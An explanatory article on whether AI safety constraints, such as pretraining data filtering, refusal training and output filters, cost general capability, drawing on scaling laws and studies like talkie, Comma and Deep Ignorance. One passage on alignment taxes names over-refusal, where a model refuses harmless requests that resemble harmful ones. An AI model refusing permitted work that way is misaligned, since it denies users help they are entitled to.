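# Do Safety Constraints and Limited Training Hold Back General AI Capability?

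## What is being asked, and how a cost in capability is measured

Safety constraints on artificial intelligence aim to prevent harm by limiting what a system learns, what it will do for a user, or when people may use it. Developers remove hazardous text from training data, train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. Sometimes a developer or a government holds a model back, or withdraws it after release. Researchers disagree about how these measures affect capability. Some expect a constrained system to be weaker even at tasks unrelated to the hazard, while others report that safety training leaves a large model as capable as before, or more so. Another question is whether a developer who expects a shutdown after the first serious harm would still have an incentive to build a highly capable system.

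Safety constraints and limited training may reduce a model's general capability, meaning how well it performs across many unrelated tasks. If a model cannot answer questions about virology but still translates, calculates and programs as well as competing models, its general capability has hardly changed.

### How developers make a general model, and where safety measures act

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text. At this stage they can apply data filtering, which removes selected text, usually text containing dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses).

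In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes the text piece by piece and predicts what comes next. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends to continue a user's text when the user wants an answer. Some safety methods work during pretraining by steering what the model learns about a target domain (the knowledge developers want to remove) into a few reserved parameters, which developers later set to zero. The retained domains are everything developers want to keep.

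Developers then shape the base model's behaviour in post-training, by showing it good answers or rewarding the answers people prefer. Most refusal training happens at this stage, and so does unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, often with filters that check its inputs and outputs, and releases it.

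| Stage | Safety measure | Where a cost would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Data filtering | Knowledge in the target domain, perhaps in neighbouring subjects |
| Pretraining | Confining knowledge to removable parameters | The same, plus extra computing |
| Post-training | Refusal training, unlearning | Skills of the model; refusals of harmless requests |
| Integration and deployment | Filters on inputs and outputs | What users receive; the model stays the same |
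| Between models | Pauses, limits on computing power | Date of the next model |
| After release | Shutdown | Users' access, and developers' later plans |

Bengio and colleagues write that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A loss of capability measured in a base model is therefore only part of the loss in a finished system.

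### Three costs

Safety measures can limit what users get from a model, reduce what the model can do, or delay the next model. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks about a reaction and a filter blocks the reply. The model is just as capable as it would be without the filter, and its developer could loosen the filter without retraining anything. If the developer had instead removed chemistry from the training data, nobody, including the developer, could get the answer from the model. If the developer had spent six months on safety testing before release, the teacher might have got a good answer, but six months later.

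Tuning can make a model more useful to its users while lowering its scores on tests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences. Human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. But the same kind of tuning slightly lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

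Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work, drew similar distinctions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He separated lost performance, the money and effort spent on alignment, and the time between pretraining a model and deploying it. He counted refusals of legitimate requests as lost performance, which is reasonable for a company losing customers. But when asking whether safety holds back capability, it is useful to separate refusals from lost ability, because a model can over-refuse (refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one) even when it has all the knowledge needed to answer.

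### Three measures

The most familiar metric is a difference in benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Researchers compare two models trained with the same amount of computing, one with the safety measure and one without, and subtract the first model's score from the second's.

Subtracting one score from the other can understate a loss when the original score was already close to chance. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions in 101 languages, on a test where guessing earns 50%. One small model, TinyAya, lost 4.40 percentage points in the languages with the most training text and only 0.26 in those with the least, where its accuracy was already close to guessing and had little room to fall.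 The paper therefore divides the loss by the margin above chance. By this measure, a fall from 90% to 86% is a loss of a tenth (4 points out of 40), and a fall from 54% to 52% is a loss of half (2 out of 4).

Formatting can also hide a small effect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that on one word-prediction test, formatting changed the scores much more than the safety intervention did. A gap of a point or two on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in capability.

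Another approach uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. Because loss falls predictably as developers use more computation, researchers can convert a difference in loss into a difference in computation. If a model with the safety measure used computation C, and an otherwise similar model without it reaches the same loss with only C′, the slowdown is C divided by C′.

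Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, calculate this slowdown by training unfiltered models of several sizes, plotting their loss against compute on logarithmic axes, and finding the compute at which the unfiltered curve matches the filtered model's loss. They do this separately for each domain. A developer wants a large slowdown in the target domain and almost none elsewhere. In medicine, their target domain, the slowdown reached 7,000 times. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use the same measure and report that their method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

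Loss is useful even for models too small to test with exams. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so poorly on the medical benchmarks, even without filtering, that the scores could not show whether filtering had any effect. However, a few wildly mispredicted words can raise the average loss, so Shilov and colleagues checked that the damage in their target domain, biology, was spread broadly across its vocabulary. Predicting text is also not the same as doing a task, so Rathi and Radford gave their largest models exams and open questions as well.

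Leike proposes a variant for models already in use, which measures how much extra computing the safer model needs per answer to recover its old performance. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the additional answers gives 30%.

Calendar delay, the remaining measure, is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe when the unconstrained model would have appeared. Leike recalls that the tuning process took about nine months for GPT-3, and that his team could later do it within three because it had kept the tools and data. He doubts that such savings will last, because more capable models will eventually need new techniques. A slowdown in computing delays a release only when computing is the bottleneck, and a month of review by outside experts delays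 a release without using any computing.

### Why matched pairs are better evidence

Comparing a cautious company's product with a less cautious one's cannot settle the question. Leike notes that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions, and that more people adopted its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which launched with fewer. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. Two companies' language models will also differ in data, size, computing power and price, and any of these could outweigh the effect of a safety measure.

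Comparing a matched pair of models rules out most of these explanations. In the cleanest version, researchers train the same design twice with the same amount of computing and change only the safety measure, as Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford did. Training everything twice is expensive, so the models tend to be small, with 254 million parameters in Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment and at most 1.8 billion in Rathi and Radford's work. Effects at that size may not carry over to the models people use.

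Outsiders rarely have access to a version of a large commercial model without its safety constraints, so some make one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) starts from four finished models of 27 to 72 billion parameters and alters their weights to cancel a single internal direction associated with refusal. The altered copies no longer refuse, and they keep most of their other abilities. Because some ability may be lost in the alteration, a small difference between an original and its copy could come from the change to the weights rather than from the safety constraints.

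Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is even easier and is common. But post-training teaches conversation, instruction-following and refusal together, so the comparison cannot show which of them changed the score.

### The "alignment tax", and how it can be negative

Researchers usually call the capability lost in making a model safer its alignment tax, or sometimes its safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attributed the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, though the term is often credited to later work by Askell and colleagues. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used it for what is lost by insisting on systems aligned with human values. markovial and Dakara also use it broadly, counting developers' time and extra computing as well as decreased performance.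 The narrower sense, lost capability alone, is more useful here because it distinguishes a less capable model from a delayed one.

Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax, or loss of capability, in 2021. They gave models programming problems with and without a long prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Small models did worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better, so their alignment tax was negative. They reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and warned that heavier interventions might still reduce capability.

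A negative tax is plausible because a model may fail a benchmark question by misreading the instruction. Training that fixes the misreading raises the score even if it adds no knowledge. *CONGRAD* (2025), a study of preference training in many languages, found slightly higher scores on two general benchmarks after this training and suggests better instruction-following as the reason.

### What people expect, and why

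There is a mathematical reason to expect safety requirements to reduce capability. The best system that meets a requirement cannot be more capable than the best of all the systems a developer could build with the same resources. But there is no loss if the most capable system happens to meet the requirement. Developers also never find the best possible system, so a requirement that pushes them towards a better training method can leave them with a more capable system than they would otherwise have built.

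Yudkowsky (2017), in *aligning adds time*, imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One builds an advanced AI carefully enough to have more than a 25% chance of aligning it, and the other takes every shortcut. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He bases this on engineering experience with projects such as rockets and space probes, where careful engineers must test more and pass up fast or easy solutions that would be fine if failure did not matter. His expectation is sensible for controlling a superintelligence, which is the task he has in mind. But it concerns delay, and gives little reason to think that teaching a present-day chatbot to refuse some requests will make it worse at algebra.

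Others expect alignment training to improve capability. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether it compromises capability and answered "an almost-categorical no" for large models, though their small models became much less capable. They add that aligned models are easier to use, which leaves little reason to deploy any other kind. But their training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and Ouyang and colleagues did no separate harmlessness training, so harmlessness training may have contributed little to the gains. A model trained only to be helpful would be a fairer comparison than a base model. By contrast, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work in which base models beat their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks, and argues that the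 usual training method narrows the range of a model's outputs by design.

On a third view, the cost depends on how far safety and capability overlap inside the model. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that each corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, and that training can push the model only a limited distance, B. If the angle between the two directions is α, a full push towards safety changes capability by B × cos α. Capability stays the same at 90 degrees, falls by half of B at 120 degrees, and rises by half of B at 60 degrees. A developer who keeps capability unchanged can still obtain B × sin α of safety, which is about 87% of the maximum at either 60 or 120 degrees.

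Young defines the tax rate as cos²α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. The rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees because squaring removes the sign. It therefore measures how entangled safety and capability are, but not whether gaining safety reduces capability. Young says that at a rate of 1 any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but under the paper's formula this is true only when the two directions are opposed.

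The more useful part of the theory predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap between features comes from the data and will persist in any model. The rest comes from crowding, because a small model has to pack many unrelated features into limited room and they overlap by accident. That part should shrink as models get wider, provided the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the width. Plotting the tax on each task against model width would separate the two, since a tax caused by crowding would fall as width increased, while one caused by a real conflict would level off. Young has not run this test, and presents the agreement with earlier experiments as illustration only. Bai and colleagues found heavy taxes in small models and none in large ones. Crowding would produce that pattern, but so would large models being better at learning to follow instructions.

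## Training on less text, or on a narrower range of text

When a developer removes text before pretraining, the model learns from less text, and often from a narrower range of it. Researchers can estimate in advance how much the smaller quantity will reduce capability, and developers have good ways to make up for it. The effect of a narrower range is harder to judge because it depends on which subjects and styles are missing. Much of the best evidence about range comes from projects unrelated to safety, such as one that trained a model only on text from before 1931 and another that used only text that anyone may legally reuse.

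### What a smaller quantity costs

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who built the language model Chinchilla, trained over 400 models of different sizes on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes their fitting method as widely used. The formula is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

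L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as the model or the body of text grows.

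Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the size penalty is 406.4 ÷ (6.9 billion)^0.34, or about 0.184. The text penalty is 410.7 ÷ (550 billion)^0.28, or about 0.212. Adding E to the two penalties gives a loss of about 2.09. If a safety filter removes 8.4% of the tokens, the text penalty rises to about 0.217, so the loss rises by about 0.005. Removing half the tokens raises the loss by about 0.045, or roughly 2%.

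Even these small increases in loss may be overestimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 values fit them badly. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, the model in the example has a loss of about 2.11. Removing 8.4% of its tokens raises this by 0.003, and removing half raises it by 0.031. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the runs and estimates b at about 0.44 or 0.46, depending on the method. Halving the text would then raise the loss by only about 0.02.

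A developer could also compensate with a larger model. To reach the original loss with half the text, the model would need about 2.3 times as many parameters under the 2022 values, or 1.7 times as many under the 2024 values. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it would rise by about 15% under the 2022 values and fall by about 15% under the 2024 values. But the larger model would cost more each time someone used it.

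These figures are rough. The example has about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the ratio that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate makes the best use of computing power. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the formula could not accurately fit both small and large models once training continued far beyond the usual ratio. A difference in the third decimal place therefore means little, but in every version of the formula, losing a few per cent of the text makes the model almost no worse.

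A tiny rise in average loss can hide a model's failure to learn a whole subject. The formula treats all tokens as interchangeable, which is reasonable only if the missing text resembles the rest. Suppose a filter removes all virology, and virology makes up 0.1% of the text on which researchers measure the loss. If the loss on virology rises by 2, the model's probability for the correct token there typically falls to about a seventh of its previous value. The overall loss rises by only 0.002, less than the 0.005 rise from removing 8.4% of tokens at random. Measuring loss separately in each domain, as Rathi and Radford did, would reveal the damage.

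### Making up for lost text

The simplest way to replace lost text is to train on the remaining text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Further repetition helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

Later developers have gone well past four passes. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected 7.6 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. Filtering cut this to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. They trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens by using many of the sources six times. For a second version, they ran through the same mixture twice, using some sources 16 times. The second version averaged 57.4% on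 eleven benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for the first.

That gain came without any new text, though the researchers also changed some training settings, which may explain part of it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, rose from 42.4% to 49.8%, but scores on the harder of two school science tests fell from 52.8% to 45.8%. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture planned for two trillion tokens from the start would have done better.

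Careful selection of training text can improve a model even when the amount of text stays the same. Kandpal and colleagues trained models of identical design, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens each from different collections. Two of the collections consisted of web pages. OSCAR had been filtered relatively little, while FineWeb reflected the best filtering practice of the time. The FineWeb model scored higher on all seven tests, including HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, where it scored 48.2% against 40.8%. Since both models trained on the same number of tokens, the difference came from which pages the collections contained and how they had been cleaned.

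The same researchers found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. Patents made up 36% of their filtered text, but patents are repetitive and use unusual wording, so the researchers gave them only 4% of Comma's training. One collection of scientific papers made up 10% of the text and received 27% of the training. Developers who make choices like these already discard or make little use of far more text than a narrow safety filter would remove, and they usually get a better model as a result.

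If the training text contains nothing on a subject, such as virology, repeating or selecting text cannot make up for the gap. If the developer has removed only some of the text on a subject, repeating what remains on it may help, provided it covers the same material as the text that was removed.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

The most extreme test of a narrow range of text is a model trained on almost nothing about the modern world. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computing on modern web pages from FineWeb.

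The two models did similarly well on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge and on standard benchmarks as a whole. When the researchers removed questions about things nobody could have known in 1930, the gap roughly halved, so about half of it was due to missing information about later events and inventions.

Training on old text hurt programming ability much more. Levine and colleagues compared pairs of models at several sizes, with one model in each pair trained on old text and the other on the web. They showed each model a few Python functions as examples, then gave it 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems, and their correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example.

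One of those answers still suggests some understanding of inverse functions, which is surprising in a model trained almost entirely on text older than the digital computer. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Scores on the programming test also improved slowly as the models trained on old text got larger. The researchers expect that a larger collection of historical text, with well over a trillion tokens, would be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

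Some of talkie's weakness comes from transcription errors in its training text rather than from the limits of what people knew in 1930. Nobody published digitally then, so software had to transcribe every page from a scan, and older software makes many mistakes on anything but clean pages with simple layouts. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same historical texts. With the same computing, a model trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. The text used to train talkie's twin was digital from the start, so comparing the two models overstates how much a narrow range of subjects weakens a model.

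Some later text got through the researchers' date filter, which caused a smaller error in the other direction. The training text covered a slightly wider range than they intended, and talkie can give a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

Differences in style can also make a model look less capable than it is. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. They removed questions that required knowledge or culture from after 1800, which left 5,362 of 10,042, and then had a modern AI model rewrite 2,048 questions in the prose of the 1800s at about the same difficulty. "Baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and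 learned from text published between 1700 and 1913.

| Model | Original questions | Later topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (text to 1930) | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (web text to 2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern text to 2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing later topics hardly changed any of the scores, but rewriting the questions raised TypewriterLM's score by about 4 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 12. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 16 points on the original test to less than 2 on the rewritten one. Much of talkie's apparent weakness in commonsense reasoning was therefore unfamiliarity with modern prose, and the modern models had a similar weakness with old prose. Both kinds of model had learned from a limited range of styles, but most benchmarks reveal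 this only in the models trained on old text.

TypewriterLM's training text was also limited in both range and quantity. Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens and went through them 2.59 times. Their model did much worse than talkie on HellaSwag and on school science. It scored lower than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters, on two of three tests and matched it on the other. Talkie had nearly twice as many parameters and almost five times as much distinct text, so its additional years of text, from 1914 to 1930, probably explain little of its advantage.

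*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, gives mixed evidence on whether training only on old text makes a model best at answering questions about the past. Talkie, which was trained this way, was best at recognising authentic period answers by giving them a higher probability than the alternatives. But when the models had to answer questions in writing, the version of talkie tuned for conversation scored 22.6 on knowledge, while the modern models Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 98.2 and 94.4. The modern models are also far more advanced in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on a narrower range of text. It does show that a model trained on a broad range of text can answer questions about a period better than one trained on little else but text from that period.

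### A model trained only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues' Comma models are a less extreme test. Their training text was up to date and covered science, law, government, programming and much else. But it included little ordinary web writing about hobbies, homes and daily life, because few website owners put such writing under an open licence.

The table compares the first version of Comma with two models that have the same number of parameters, which other developers trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. It also includes Qwen3 8B, a stronger 2025 model trained on 36 times as many tokens. For the Python tests, Kandpal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked.

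| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | LLaMA 7B | MPT-7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 42.4% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 77.0% |
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 52.8% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| Python (HumanEval) | 36.5% | 19.9% | 27.3% | 94.5% |
| Python (MBPP) | 35.5% | 27.9% | 33.2% | 67.5% |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 62.6% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Practical physical knowledge (PIQA) | 70.8% | 77.2% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
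| Average of eleven tests | 54.7% | 53.4% | 54.3% | 71.3% |

On average, Comma did as well as the models with the same training budget. It did better in academic subjects and programming, which its training text covered well, and worse on everyday scenes and practical knowledge. The version trained on two trillion tokens followed the same pattern. It averaged 57.4%, between Llama 2 at 55.8% and DeepSeekLLM at 58.8%. It solved 44.2% of the HumanEval problems, compared with Llama 2's 26.1%, but scored 64.4% on HellaSwag, compared with Llama 2's 76.2%.

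The HellaSwag results show that quantity and range are separate problems. Qwen3 8B had 36 times as much training as LLaMA 7B and many later improvements, yet it scored only 0.8 points higher. Comma scored about 14 points below both, and doubling its training raised its score by less than 2 points, so more text of the same kind was not going to close the gap. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work finding that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in their collection.

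Their controlled experiment with small models gave similar results. The model trained on Comma's text matched the FineWeb model on school science, at 38.0%, and scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 29.5% against 29.1%. It scored 8.3 points lower on HellaSwag and 7.6 points lower on PIQA. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between finished models because only the training text differed. However, models this small score not far above chance on MMLU.

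The cause of Comma's large deficit to Qwen3 8B in programming and academic subjects is less certain. Qwen3 8B was trained on far more text, with more computing and newer methods, and Kandpal and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair. Their filtered collection of openly licensed text would have to be repeated nearly 80 times to match Qwen3 8B's 36 trillion training tokens. But the supply of such text is growing quickly, and about half of the raw collection dates from 2020 or later.

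Website owners who refuse to let AI companies use their pages raise a similar problem. Kandpal and colleagues note that the number of sites blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, rose sharply in mid-2023. Comma's results suggest that a developer could lose most of the web and still train a model that does well in science and programming, provided papers and code remain available. The effect of milder restrictions would depend on which owners refuse. If they are a random selection, the effect resembles that of a small cut in quantity, which does little harm to capability. If most newspapers or most medical publishers refuse, the model will know less about current affairs or medicine, even though its average loss barely changes.

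Restrictions of this kind would harm models much more in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection of openly licensed German text to date, at about 155 billion tokens. If the formula from 2022 holds for German, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on that much text would have a loss about 0.09 higher than with 550 billion tokens, and four passes over the text would recover most of the difference. The narrow range of the text is a bigger problem than its quantity. News makes up 47% of the tokens, much of it from historical newspapers, and books and other cultural texts make up another 35%. Scientific text makes up only 0.54%, less than a billion tokens. Repeating so little text would not make up for the lack of scientific material, and a developer would probably have to add text in English or other languages.

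### When missing text costs skills as well as facts

A model trained without certain texts won't learn facts that appear only in them, but it can still learn a skill if other texts give it practice. Grammar and simple arithmetic appear in cookbooks, court reports and newspapers of any period, which probably explains why talkie did well at both despite being trained on very little modern text. Python appears almost only in programs and writing about them, so a model trained on neither can do little more than imitate the examples in its prompt.

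Some text also teaches skills beyond its own subject. Kandpal and colleagues included program code partly because earlier research had found that it improves reasoning as well as coding, so removing all code would probably make a model worse at more than programming. Everyday writing is another example. Without it, Comma did worse on tests about ordinary activities and physical objects. Filtering out one hazardous subject is much less likely to have such broad effects, unless the filter also removes the basic science that other subjects share.

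Later training can make up for a gap in pretraining. A developer who publishes as ricdomolm further trained both talkie and its web-trained twin on records of AI agents repairing software, then tested them on real programming tasks. According to Hugging Face's *talkie-1930-coder* page, the version built on talkie trained on 100,000 such records and solved an average of 20 of 446 tasks (4.48%) over five runs. The web-trained version solved 5.75% of the same tasks, according to Featherless' *talkie web coder* page. The margins of error overlap, so the original models' large difference in programming ability had nearly disappeared.

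This result is encouraging for developers who want to add a skill later, but it is weak evidence that the original gap did no lasting harm. Both models failed more than 94% of the tasks, so a difference between them would be hard to detect. The additional training also gave talkie a large amount of the text it had been missing. A developer can repair a skill this way only if suitable text exists, the developer is willing to use it, and the model has enough general ability to learn from it. Talkie had that ability because its old text was plentiful and varied. TypewriterLM, with a fifth as much text, was already weak at the general tasks that any later training would have to build on.

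## Removing dangerous text before training

A safety filter usually leaves a much narrower gap in the training data than the gaps that weakened talkie and Comma. Developers use it to remove text on one hazardous subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, and keep the rest. How much general capability the model loses then depends mostly on how much harmless text the filter removes by mistake, and on which subjects that text covers.

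### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of trying to build a language model that lacked the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The researchers could not safely publish work on the most dangerous facts, so they used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. It is a public multiple-choice test of 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The answers are harmless in themselves, but someone building a weapon would need that kind of knowledge.

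The researchers first built a list of keywords. A language model read 15,231 research papers on the hazardous topics and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program searched more than 400 million documents and approved any that contained fewer than two of the terms. About 92% passed.

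A keyword search takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a news report about a vaccine. The second step was therefore a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a document is to be hazardous. It checked only the documents that the keyword search had flagged.

The researchers then chose a very low threshold of 0.0105, so the filter discarded any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. This removed about 5% of documents from the collection for the final stage of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

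Discarding documents leaves less training text, which could weaken a model whatever the documents were about. To isolate the effect of the missing subject, researchers have to make up for the lost text. O'Brien and colleagues used a little of the remaining text twice when training their filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started with a larger pool and drew filtered and unfiltered collections of equal size from it (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025).

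The last step is to train a model from scratch on the remaining text, which takes far more computation than the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive filter, including building the classifier, added only 0.83% to the computation for training.

### Why neighbouring subjects suffer first

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Lowering a filter's threshold for removing documents raises recall but usually lowers precision. On a test collection, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it caught were harmless.

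Precision is probably much lower on the open web because hazardous documents are rare there, whereas they made up over a third of the test collection. If 1,000 documents in every million were hazardous, the keyword list would catch about 980 of them. But it removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents, or 84,200 in every million, so its precision would be about 1%. Nobody knows the true number, but the classifier, with its threshold at 0.5, removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the keyword list alone.

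The harmless documents that a filter removes come mostly from subjects close to the target. The keyword list included "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. A Python manual is unlikely to contain two such terms, while an immunology textbook will contain dozens. Outside the target domain, a classifier also tends to score medicine and ordinary biology highest, so a developer who lowers the threshold removes these next. Chen and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where an overly aggressive filter affected chemistry and biology most.

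Such a loss may barely change the score on a general benchmark. MMLU, an academic exam, covers 57 subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues count only four of them as biology. If a filter lowered scores in those four by 10 points and changed nothing else, the average across subjects would fall by 0.7 points.

### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models of identical design on filtered and unfiltered text. Some filters discarded every document flagged by the keyword list, while others used the classifier to keep the harmless ones. Pretraining had a main stage of 500 billion tokens and a final stage of 50 billion, and the filter could differ between the two.

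A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To make the test a better measure of knowledge, the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer. In the table, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

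| Filter (main stage, final stage) | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Keywords, keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Keywords, classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier, classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

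The filter in the third row cut the model's margin above chance on hazardous biology from 18 points to 9 when the answer options were visible. When the options were hidden, the margin fell by about 84%. The model's MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points.

Filtering by keywords alone in both stages lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the margin above chance. Letting the classifier restore documents that the keywords had flagged in the final stage recovered nearly all of this loss. Filtering mistakes would probably do the most harm in that stage, because about 30% of its text was academic.

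The gain of 7 points on LAMBADA is probably noise. There is no obvious reason why filtering out virology would make a model better at finishing stories, and the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on the same test in another comparison in the paper. Without LAMBADA, the first and third rows have almost the same average on general tests, 59.0% and 59.2%. Since there is only one model for each filter, a difference of a point or two in either direction means little.

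The result is still good evidence that a broad, imprecise filter does little harm to general capability. The keyword list removed about a twelfth of all documents, most of them probably harmless, and the model's general performance barely dropped. But a vaccine researcher who needs the virology that WMDP-Bio tests would find the filtered model much worse.

### What Anthropic's 33% means

Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from their training data. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and the filtered model scored 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% cut, although the scores differ by 2.9 percentage points.

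The larger figure is the drop as a share of the unfiltered model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing. That model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, a drop of 2.9 points, or one third. This is a fair way to describe the change, but dividing by such a small margin makes the result imprecise. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the drop could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The unfiltered model had also learned very little of the hazardous material, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well filtering would work on a model that had mastered it.

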